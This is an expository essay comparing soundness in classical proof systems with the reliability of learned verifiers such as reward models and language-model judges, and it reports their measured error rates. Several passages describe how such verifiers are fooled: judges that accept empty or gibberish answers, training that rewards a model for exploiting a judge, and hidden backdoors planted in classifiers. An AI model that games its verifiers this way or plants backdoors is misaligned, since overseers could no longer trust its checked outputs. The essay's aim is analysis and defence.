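# What soundness means when the verifier is itself a learned model

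## What soundness promises in a proof system, and what a trained verifier is

In computational complexity theory, a proof system is a procedure by which one party, the *prover*, convinces another, the *verifier*, that a claim is true. The prover produces the claim and an argument for it, and the verifier reads both and accepts or rejects the claim. The prover may have far more computing power than the verifier and may be dishonest. Theorists want such a system to be complete and sound. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true claims with high probability when given an honest argument. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability whatever the prover does.

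AI developers now also use *learned verifiers*, which are models trained on examples of good and bad answers to accept, reject or score what other models write. Like the verifier in a proof system, a learned verifier checks arguments from an untrusted source for someone who wants to rely on them. But it learns its behaviour from data, and so it makes errors. It is not obvious how much of the classical meaning of soundness still applies, so this section starts with that meaning.

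### The definition

Fix a set of possible claims, some true and some false. Prover and verifier exchange messages about one claim x, the verifier may toss coins along the way, and at the end it accepts or rejects. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such interactive proofs in 1985. In the version that Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, restate, a verifier V comes with two error terms:

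- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover P such that, for every true claim x, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness.** For every false claim x and every prover P′, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P′] ≤ ε_s.

ε_s bounds the *soundness error*, the largest probability that any prover can get a given false claim accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day require only that the two error terms add up to less than 1, while textbook definitions often require each to be at most 1/3. The exact constant matters little, because repeating the protocol can shrink the errors.

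What matters is where the word "every" stands. Take a prover that follows a fixed strategy: the probability then covers the verifier's own coin tosses and nothing else. Claims and provers fall under "every", so a verifier that one strange argument can fool about one strange false claim is not sound, even if nobody would meet that argument by accident in a thousand years. The prover may know the verifier's program line by line and may compute for as long as it likes. (Cryptographers often settle for a promise against provers with limited computing time, one of several weaker definitions.)

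This strictness allows the verifier to be weak. The MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) restates the field's best-known theorem, that an efficient verifier can use an untrusted prover to check any claim decidable with polynomial memory. This class probably includes many claims that the verifier could not decide alone.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that illustrates every part of the definition. The claim is that AB = C for n × n matrices A, B and C. The prover supplies only C as its argument.

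The verifier could multiply A by B and compare, but multiplying is slow. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected multiplication would one day take only about n² arithmetic operations, roughly the number needed to write down the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that about n^2.25 operations are enough, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches this exponent. In November OpenAI argued in a preprint that no algorithm can do better. Freivalds' check takes about n² operations, so for large matrices it takes fewer than any known way of recomputing the product.

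The verifier proceeds as follows.

1. It tosses n fair coins and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. It computes Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr. Each of these is a matrix times a single column, which takes about n² operations.
3. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr and rejects otherwise.

If C is the true product, the two columns agree for every r, so the verifier never rejects a true claim. The work lies in the other case. Karlin, Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, notes from a course on randomised algorithms, prove that a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry, say d_ij in row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if Dr is zero in every place, and so only if it is zero in place i:

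Σ_k d_ik r_k = 0, which is the same as r_j = −(1/d_ij) · Σ_{k≠j} d_ik r_k.

Once the verifier has tossed every coin except the j-th, the right-hand side is a fixed number. The j-th coin comes up 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and at most one of those values can equal that number, so the two sides are equal with probability at most 1/2.

A small example shows that the bound is tight. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the coin flips give r = (1, 1), the verifier computes A(Br) = (41, 93) and Cr = (41, 94), and rejects. If they give r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), and it accepts. The verifier accepts whenever r ends in 0, which is true of two of the four possible columns, so it accepts the wrong product with probability exactly one half.

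An error bound of 1/2 is weak, so the verifier repeats the check k times with new coins and accepts only if every round passes. The prover has already handed over C, so D stays fixed. Because the new coins are independent of the old ones, the bound of 1/2 holds in each round regardless of the earlier results. The bounds therefore multiply, and a wrong C passes all k rounds with probability at most 2^−k. Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million for twenty times the work. Karlin and colleagues also note a quicker method, in which the verifier works in arithmetic modulo a prime d and draws each entry of r from 0 to d − 1, so that a single round has error at most 1/d.

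The derivation holds for every nonzero D, no matter how the prover chose C or how long it searched for the most deceptive one. A guarantee about the average wrong matrix would not have been enough. Suppose another check always passed half of the wrong matrices and always caught the rest. Its error rate over a random sample of wrong matrices would look the same as Freivalds', but repeating it would not make it more reliable, since a prover could choose a matrix from the half that passes and pass every round.

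### What the definition takes for granted

*A correct procedure.* The bound of 1/2 is proved for an algorithm, so it applies to a program only if the program implements that algorithm correctly. Suppose a bug makes the program compare only the first entries of A(Br) and Cr. If C is filled with random numbers, its first row is nearly always wrong and the program will usually still reject it, so a tester who tried thousands of such matrices would probably not notice the bug. A prover who knew of the bug could keep the first row correct and put anything in the second, and the program would accept every time.

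When a verifier's guarantee comes from randomness, it needs new random choices each time, and the prover must not be able to foresee them. If the prover knows that r will be (1, 1), it can add 1 to one entry of the correct C and subtract 1 from its neighbour in the same row. Cr does not change, so the wrong C always passes. More rounds do not help if the verifier draws its choices of r once and reuses them. With matrices of 1,000 columns and a stored list of 20 choices of r, a prover who has read the list can always find a wrong C that passes all 20 checks, because 20 homogeneous linear equations in 1,000 unknowns have nonzero solutions. Some sound verifiers need no randomness, such as a program that checks a formal proof line by line.

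Soundness is defined in terms of false claims, so whether a claim is false can't depend on the verifier's verdict. The matrices A and B, for example, have one product whether or not anyone checks it. If "true" meant only "accepted by this verifier", every verifier would be perfectly sound, including one that accepts everything.

"Soundness" has an older meaning in logic, where a system of deduction is sound if its rules derive only true conclusions from true premises. This is a property of the rules and involves no probability or adversary. A proof checker can be sound in both senses: if the logic is sound and the program applies its rules correctly, the checker never accepts a false claim, so its soundness error is 0. Freivalds' check is sound in the complexity theorist's sense, although it occasionally accepts a false product. Some recent machine learning papers use "soundness error" more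 loosely to mean the acceptance of a single wrong step, which fits neither definition.

### Building a trained verifier

Most claims that people bring to an AI system are in ordinary language, and unlike claims about matrix products, they can't be decided by any known algorithm. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to train verifiers, since formal methods do not cover the range of areas in which people use language models (systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it). The paper also reports that learned verifiers contributed to the gold-level results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers use learned verifiers to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through unfinished ones, and to supply the reward when they train a model further.

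An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole answer. The method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which used school-level arithmetic problems. The researchers had a language model write many solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On a new problem, the first model writes many solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the output. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the training data as triples of a problem, a candidate solution, and a label of right or wrong. The score is thus an estimated probability that the answer is right. It is weak evidence about the reasoning, because a solution that reaches the correct answer through mistakes gets the same label as a flawless one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025)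 gives such solutions as a reason to evaluate the steps as well.

A *process reward model* does that. It scores each step of a *reasoning trace*, the sequence of written steps that a model offers in support of its answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) people labelled the steps, and the model learned to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) writes the score out as a conditional probability:

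r_t = Pr(step t contains no error | the problem and steps 1 to t).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training in which each step is labeled +1 (correct), 0 (neutral) or −1 (incorrect), and the loss is computed only where a step ends. It cautions that the labels mark whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A trace can consist of valid steps that make no progress toward the answer.

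Because human labels are expensive, developers often use a language model to generate labels instead. The model completes a trace from step t many times, and the label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. A verifier trained on these labels estimates how likely a partial solution is to lead to the correct answer, rather than whether the latest step is correct. A wrong step will score well if the completing model usually corrects it, and a correct step may score badly if the remaining problem is hard. Verifiers trained on either kind of label are called process reward models, so readers have to check which kind a paper uses.

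To accept or reject a whole trace, the developer has to combine its step scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Other common rules use the lowest score or the last step's score. Two invented traces show how much the results of these rules can differ.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
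| forty steps at 0.98 each | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the product rejects both traces, the minimum rejects only the one with a suspicious step, and the last-step rule accepts both. The product penalizes longer traces because small doubts accumulate. The last-step rule makes sense if the score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, because the estimate at the last step takes all the earlier steps into account. It makes much less sense for a model that predicts whether each step is correct, because the last score may mean nothing after an error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* deliberately trained its model only on steps up to the first mistake, and the formal treatment by Balcan and colleagues allows a verifier to output anything on a step that follows a faulty one.

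The remaining kind, a *language-model judge*, needs no training of its own. It is a general-purpose language model that receives the problem, the answer and an instruction to say whether the answer is right. It is still a learned verifier because its verdicts depend on the data the model was trained on. A judge can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a model asked to judge only the final answer can first go through the intermediate steps in its own reasoning, and strengthens this habit by rewarding correct final verdicts. Judges and reward models have become harder to tell apart. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains language models to reply in words, with a yes or no for the whole answer, a verdict on each step, or a written rationale before each verdict.

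### What training does to the three assumptions

None of these verifiers carries out a procedure that anyone has proved correct. Outcome reward models, process reward models and judges all predict what a correct check would have returned. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes process reward models from tests that a program derives from a declared specification, whose result is "checked rather than predicted". The developer of a learned verifier has a measured average accuracy instead of a theorem. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a verifier that reads computer code. Training it to make few errors on average can make it very probably right about a new piece of code, but a prover can still fool it with code written for the purpose. Paradise points out that a user who knows a model is right on 99% of inputs still doesn't know whether to believe a particular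 output. The buggy version of Freivalds' check would also have scored close to 100% on random matrices.

Most reward models use no randomness when they score a text. They give the same text the same score each time, so with a fixed threshold they either always accept a given argument or never do. The soundness error on any one false claim is therefore either 0 or 1. Either no argument gets the claim accepted, or some argument always does, and a prover that has found it can use it again. The same is true of the verifier with the stored list of columns. A language model acting as a judge usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same answer can end in different verdicts. This randomness is fresh on each run, but nobody has shown that it catches each false claim with some minimum probability, as the randomness in Freivalds' algorithm does, and an argument that misleads a judge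 once tends to mislead it again.

How independent truth is of the verifier depends on where the standard comes from. An outcome reward model trained against an answer key keeps that independence for the answer, because the key existed before the verifier, but loses it for the argument, which the key doesn't cover. With human step labels, the standard is what the labellers thought, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists such imperfect supervision among the reasons process reward models are open to bias and exploitation. Labels from sampled completions are even less independent, because a "good step" then means one from which a particular model tends to succeed, so changing the model changes the standard. A judge has no built-in standard. If someone compares its verdicts with an answer key, truth is as independent as it was for the matrices. But if its verdict is the only score recorded, a claim counts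 as false only when the judge rejects it, so the record can't show that the judge accepted a false claim.

Balcan and colleagues assume an oracle, such as a human expert, whose answer on each step is correct by definition. The learned verifier is supposed to agree with the oracle, and any disagreement counts as the verifier's error. Assuming that the expert is never wrong is mild for school arithmetic but strong for a research proof that few people can read.

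## Weaker senses of soundness that can apply to a trained verifier

A developer who cannot prove that a learned verifier meets the classical definition of soundness may still be able to guarantee a weaker property. Papers on learned verification use "soundness" for several such properties. A verifier can satisfy one and fail the others, so each needs a full definition.

Let x be a problem, z a solution to it (an answer together with the argument for it), and W(x) the set of wrong solutions to x. Papers define "wrong" differently. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a solution as wrong when its final answer is wrong. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) counts it as wrong if any step is faulty, even if the answer is right. A trained verifier V usually reads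 a single solution and then decides whether to accept it. In that setting, a prover is just a rule for choosing z, so a guarantee about every prover is the same as a guarantee about every z.

- **Worst-case soundness.** For every x and every z in W(x), Pr[V accepts (x, z)] ≤ ε. The probability covers only V's own randomness. This is the classical definition, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, adopt it with ε = 0.
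- **Soundness on most problems.** For x drawn from a distribution D, Pr[some z in W(x) has an acceptance probability above ε] ≤ δ. V may fail completely on a few problems, but on the rest no argument works. The "trustable" verifiers of Balcan and colleagues meet this condition with ε = 0.
- **Limited-prover soundness.** For every prover P in a class C and every x, Pr[P(x) is in W(x) and V accepts it] ≤ ε. Kirchner and colleagues take C to be the models of the same family as the honest prover.
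- **Average-case soundness.** For pairs (x, z) drawn from a fixed distribution, Pr[V accepts (x, z) | z is in W(x)] ≤ ε. The left-hand side is the *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong solutions that V accepts.
- **Oracle-relative soundness.** Any of the four conditions above, with W(x) replaced by the set of solutions that some oracle rejects. The oracle's answers count as correct by definition.

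### What "1% error" can mean

A deterministic verifier's soundness error on any one false claim is either 0 or 1. A reported error of 1% must therefore be a share of some collection of problems or solutions, rather than the chance that the verifier accepts a particular false claim, and the choice of collection matters a good deal.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 problems with 100 wrong solutions each, and the verifier accepts 10,000 of these million solutions, a false-acceptance rate of 1%. If all the accepted solutions belong to the same 100 problems, the verifier rejected every wrong solution tested on the other 99% of problems. But the errors could also be spread evenly, one per problem, and then a prover that can find those solutions can get a wrong solution accepted on every problem.

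Papers may also report the share of all solutions, right and wrong, on which the verifier errs. In the framework of Balcan and colleagues, "simple verification" bounds this share. If a fraction q of the solutions are wrong, a verifier that errs on a fraction e of all solutions can still have a false-acceptance rate as high as e/q. For example, if 5% of solutions are wrong and the verifier errs on 1% of all solutions, it could be accepting a fifth of the wrong ones.

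### Which sense implies which

Worst-case soundness implies the next three senses for any choice of D, C or sampling distribution. Soundness on most problems implies average-case soundness, with a false-acceptance rate of at most δ/q + ε, if the test problems also come from D. This holds no matter who writes the solutions. Limited-prover soundness implies average-case soundness, with a bound of ε/q, if the sampled solutions come from a prover in C. No other implications hold in general, as three invented verifiers show. Each verifier judges every solution correctly except those named in the table.

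| Verifier wrongly accepts | Worst-case | Most problems | Limited-prover | Average-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one meaningless string, on any problem | no | no | only if no prover in C writes it | yes |
| any solution containing a secret password | no | no | yes, if provers in C can't guess it | yes |
| every solution to one rare problem | no | yes | no, if a prover in C gets it wrong | yes |

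The "yes" entries for average-case soundness assume that people wrote the test solutions in the ordinary way. The verifier with the meaningless string can have a false-acceptance rate of 0 on all the solutions anyone has ever written, even though every problem has a wrong solution that it accepts. Real judges have flaws of this sort. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies language-model judges that accept empty or nonsensical responses to math problems.

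The password verifier also has a realistic counterpart. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can use digital signatures to add a hidden mechanism to any classifier, which lets whoever holds the key get any application approved by changing a few of its least significant bits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key who can query both the original and altered classifiers cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The altered classifier will therefore do as well as the original on the bank's accuracy test.

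Oracle-relative soundness lies outside this ordering because the oracle can be wrong. If an expert approves a polished but invalid proof, a verifier that accepts it has made no error relative to the expert. Balcan and colleagues define correctness by a "gold standard reasoner" that supplies the correct solutions, so a verifier that is sound relative to it must reject even a valid proof if the reasoner would not have produced it. Some theorems about debate, in which two provers argue before a verifier, are also oracle-relative. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, debate can check any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of queries to a black box representing human judgement.

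The idealisation can be as simple as ignoring rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) studied programs that certify properties of neural networks. The certificates are sound for a network computed with full precision, but deployed networks round their numbers. The researchers built networks that detect the order and precision of the rounding and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every certifier they tested.

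### What a limit on the prover rests on

Cryptographers have long accepted soundness that holds only against limited provers. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, call a protocol an *argument*, rather than a proof, if the verifier's confidence must rest on an assumption. (This is a different sense of the word from the prover's argument for a claim.) One of their protocols assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, so a prover with a fast factoring method could "prove" false statements. Barak and Goldreich, in *Universal Arguments and their Applications*, define soundness against provers that are polynomial-size circuits. For every family of such circuits, the chance of getting a false claim of length n accepted must be *negligible*, meaning it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p.

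Their construction uses a hash function, which compresses long inputs into short outputs. There are more inputs than outputs, so some pairs of inputs must collide, meaning they share an output. If the function is collision-resistant, no efficient algorithm finds such a pair. Barak and Goldreich show how to turn any efficient prover that fools their verifier into an efficient algorithm for finding collisions. Convincing arguments for false claims may therefore well exist, and the construction guarantees only that no efficient prover can find them.

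*Sable* (2026) describes a system that lets a prover show that a language model's output is exactly what its stated computation produces. The soundness theorem treats a particular hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function that returns a fresh random value for each new input. A prover that makes at most Q queries to it gets a false statement accepted with probability at most about Q · 2^−103.4, plus a term of order Q²/2^256. For 2^60 queries, roughly a billion billion, this probability is below one in ten trillion. The theorem covers the computation and not the truth of the model's answer, so if the model is a judge, the system can prove that it output "yes" but not that "yes" is correct.

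To make the same kind of promise about a neural network, a developer would need to replace the hash function with a problem that is stated independently of the verifier and that many people have tried and failed to solve. The developer would also need a proof that fooling the verifier would solve that problem. Nobody has given such a proof for an ordinary reward model or language-model judge.

Declaring that the prover is a model of a certain size does not fill the gap. Brassard and Crépeau already remarked that complexity theory could not yet make use of a time limit on its own. Suppose that a learned verifier V runs quickly and that an answer key quickly settles whether a solution is wrong. Then a wrong solution that V accepts is easy to recognise, so the search for one belongs to the class NP, and a proof that no efficient prover can succeed would also prove that P ≠ NP. *Adversarially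 Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for classifiers under small changes to the input. If efficient attackers do measurably worse than unlimited ones, and the inputs are easy to sample, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. The claim that a network's errors exist but efficient provers cannot find them is therefore of cryptographic strength.

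The same paper shows that a designer can add computational hardness from outside the learned model. Each genuine input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input without a valid one. An attacker who alters the input would have to forge a new signature. But the learned part is as easy to fool as before, and the method seems of little use for judging solutions from an untrusted prover, since the prover writes the whole solution and no trusted party has signed it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a further reason for caution. If the coordinates of an input are independent and the classifier starts with a constant error rate, a polynomial-time attack can find misclassified inputs by changing only about √n of the n coordinates. The coordinates of text aren't independent, so this result doesn't settle the case of written arguments.

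*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closest to finding hardness inside the network. Its networks take whole numbers from a bounded range as input, and the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses them, so some distinct inputs must produce nearly identical outputs from that layer. Under standard assumptions about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, no efficient algorithm can find a pair whose outputs are nearly as close. The later layers cannot stretch or shrink distances by much, so it is also hard to find distinct inputs that the whole network maps this close together.

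For a verifier, this would rule out attacks in which the prover finds two different inputs that the network can barely distinguish. It would not stop the network from giving a high score to an ordinary wrong solution because it learned the wrong pattern from its data. The trainer could also still carry out the attack, by choosing the random matrix so as to know a hidden vector that produces a near-collision when added to any input. Even someone with all the weights has almost no chance of telling such a matrix from one generated honestly.

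Hardness assumptions can fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Five days earlier, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) had discussed a new quantum attack on certain structured lattice problems, though the attack is far from practical at present. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the result of Bogdanov and colleagues relies on, and the reviewers took its findings as evidence in favour of those lattices. When a single discovery weakens a public assumption, everyone knows which systems to re-examine. A reward model has at most its own record of surviving attacks, which its developer has to restart after retraining.

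A weaker sense of soundness might rest partly on an assumption that the verifier is competent. *Trust but Verify* (2026) discusses a condition from research on human judges, who must be able to confirm valid responses and spot errors before they tire. A language model with fixed weights doesn't automatically meet this condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accepted answers were not much more accurate than rejected ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the results were strong in chemistry and physics. Researchers can measure this kind of competence, but they have to measure it separately for each subject.

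How long a prover has to find an attack also differs between the two settings. Brassard and Crépeau point out that in some protocols the prover has to break the assumption during the exchange, so an attack that needs months of computing is harmless. But a prover can spend months searching for an attack on a fixed verifier with no fresh randomness, and any attack it finds will keep working until someone changes the verifier.

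### Whether the worst case is the right demand

Worst-case soundness is arguably the wrong requirement, because real provers have limited time and skill. Kirchner and colleagues make the best case for this view. They ask whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training, so the verifier has to withstand only the kind of models that people actually ask for answers. They add that perfect robustness is unrealistic for models and humans alike. A meaningless string that fools the verifier does no harm if no prover ever writes it. Insisting on worst-case soundness can also increase the total number of mistakes. Balcan and colleagues show in *Verify to Amplify* that a learner forbidden ever to accept a faulty step may make exponentially more of them.

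I would be easier to accept this if provers stayed as they were when someone tested the verifier.

 

Balcan and colleagues describe a reasoning model that backs up when the verifier rejects a step in its solution, then tries other steps until the verifier accepts. Because the verifier's feedback changes the solution, the final version no longer comes from the distribution on which the verifier was trained.

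The soundness error is the maximum, over provers, of the chance that V accepts a false claim, and training on V's verdicts optimises the prover to maximise the chance that V accepts. This need not cause a problem when the model can solve the task, because correct solutions are already rewarded, but when it can't, the only solutions rewarded are wrong ones that V accepts.

This search is far from exhaustive, because training can reward only what the model happens to write, and a flaw that its answers never trigger stays unused. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how models come to exploit judges, therefore had a model produce a given type of empty answer about 4% of the time and required the judge to accept at least one such string about 10% of the time. That gives roughly one rewarded response per training step.

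The objection therefore succeeds against requiring soundness for every possible string, at least where nobody is deliberately attacking the verifier. But it supports requiring limited-prover soundness instead, and average-case soundness is not enough. The class C also has to include the provers that selection and training produce, as well as anyone who can edit the text before the verifier reads it. A class based on today's models may be too small for the next ones.

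### Accuracy, calibration and adversarial robustness

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right on some distribution. It lumps false acceptances together with false rejections, so a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate when 95% of the solutions are correct. A verifier with high accuracy on a benchmark can also still behave terribly elsewhere. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model against the reward model ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The trained model's gibberish received a mean score of 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers from GPT-5.

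A guarantee that holds only on average is less worrying for the prover than for the verifier. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to prove their answers to a verification algorithm that is sound in the worst case. The model succeeds only on most inputs, but when its answer is wrong, the verifier rejects it with high probability, which alerts the user.

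A verifier is *calibrated* if its scores match frequencies, so that nine in ten of the solutions it scores at 0.9 are correct. A verifier that gives every solution the same score, equal to the overall share of correct ones, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Calibration also doesn't identify which tenth of the solutions scored at 0.9 is wrong, and a dishonest prover can submit only those. Conversely, a verifier that scores every correct solution 0.6 and every wrong one 0.1 is badly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 it never accepts a wrong solution.

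*Adversarial robustness* concerns small changes to an input. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) defines a robust classifier as one that is still right when an adversary shifts a typical input by at most a radius ε, with the size of the shift measured by a norm. Soundness has no radius, so a verifier can be robust around every solution in its test set and still be unsound because it accepts a meaningless string that resembles none of them. A sound verifier may also fail a robustness test, for instance by rejecting a correct proof because of one misspelt word, which is a failure of completeness.

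People usually test robustness by checking that the verdict stays the same under small changes to the input. This can be the wrong goal for written arguments, because changing one minus sign to a plus can make a valid proof invalid, and the verdict should then change too.

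## Estimating how often trained verifiers accept false claims

Average-case soundness is the easiest sense of soundness to measure. A developer collects wrong arguments from some source, sets the score above which the verifier accepts an argument, and records the share that it accepts. This share estimates the false-acceptance rate for arguments from that source.

A false-acceptance rate estimated from a sample needs a confidence interval. Suppose the verifier accepts none of 300 independent wrong arguments. If its true false-acceptance rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. In general, zero acceptances in n arguments give an upper bound of roughly 3/n, and three acceptances in 300 would give about 2.6%. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check bring the error below one in a million, but showing the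 same rate for a learned verifier by testing would take about three million wrong arguments without a single acceptance. The bound would still hold only for the distribution those arguments were drawn from.

The arguments also have to be independent, but test sets often contain many solutions to the same problem. Suppose the 300 wrong arguments are ten attempts at each of 30 problems. If the verifier gives all ten attempts at a problem the same verdict, the test has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

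Raising the threshold lowers the false-acceptance rate but raises the false-rejection rate, the share of correct arguments the verifier rejects. A false-acceptance rate means little without the false-rejection rate, because a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a wrong argument. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, lists a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A language-model verifier tested on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers used to test the reward model were created by artificial corruption, and such errors may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes on its own.

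Papers also disagree about which error to call a "false positive". In *Checking the Checkers* it means a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) it means a correct proof that the verifier rejects, and the paper reports rates of up to 37.3% for prompts designed to find errors. A reader who assumed the first meaning would mistake these very strict verifiers for lax ones. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), which tests how well language models find memory bugs in programs, a "positive" is a bug, so a false acceptance is a false negative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 1,262 bugs, missed 4 and raised 354 false alarms, so its false-acceptance rate was 4 in 1,266, or 0.3%. CPAchecker, a conventional program-analysis tool, made no errors on the same benchmarks but gave no verdict in 247 cases.

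### Error rates by model

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Experts with PhD-level training had decided which proofs were valid. The table converts some of the results to the two rates.

| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
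| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the proofs. They had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times, dropped the proofs that were trivial to judge, and kept plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied. The tested models would probably make fewer errors on an ordinary sample of proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the test.

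The models differ in strictness at least as much as in skill. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often because it treated a conventional omission as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected very few valid proofs but accepted most of the invalid ones. The table can't show which would be the better verifier if both were equally strict.

A verifier may also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose explanations agreed with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

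### Comparing verifiers at the same false-rejection rate

One way to compare verifiers fairly is to fix one error rate and measure the other. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) limit the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, then measure how many invalid ones it catches. They have scientific discovery in mind, where valid solutions are rare and rejecting one is a serious loss, but experts don't have time to read every solution.

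Their baseline is voting. A model judges the whole solution 16 times, and the share of "reject" verdicts is the score. Their own method splits the work in two, on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one:

1. A *proposer* divides the solution into halves and then quarters. It searches the whole and each part for possible errors, with the full solution always in view.
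2. A *validator* receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per proposed error.
3. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error received, since a single real error is enough to invalidate a proof.

The researchers also trained a version of the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 labelled errors. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's own ability. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones.

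| Method | Putnam100 (competition) | Hard2Verify (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Proposing, then validating | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Splitting the task helped on all three benchmarks. Training the validator helped a lot on Putnam100, a little on the research problems and not at all on Hard2Verify, where Nie and colleagues say the proposer had become the bottleneck. All the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones written by people, and all the invalid ones come from language models. If the researchers built the Putnam part of the training data the same way, some of the large gain on Putnam100 may have come from the validator learning to recognise the style of official solutions.

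More votes did not close the gap. When the researchers increased the number of whole-solution verdicts from 16 to 64, the share of invalid solutions that voting rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. These figures come from a single sequence of verdicts, so they differ slightly from the table. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a given solution, but they don't help if the model rejects some valid solution more often than many invalid ones. Judges that share errors have the same problem.

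The test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit lets the verifier reject at most one valid solution. The result of 62.3% has a margin of ±0.8 points, but this covers only the variation from resampling verdicts on the same solutions. The trained verifier accepted about 22 of the 59 invalid solutions, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 26% to 50% for its false-acceptance rate. The true interval should be wider because the 94 solutions answer only 20 problems.

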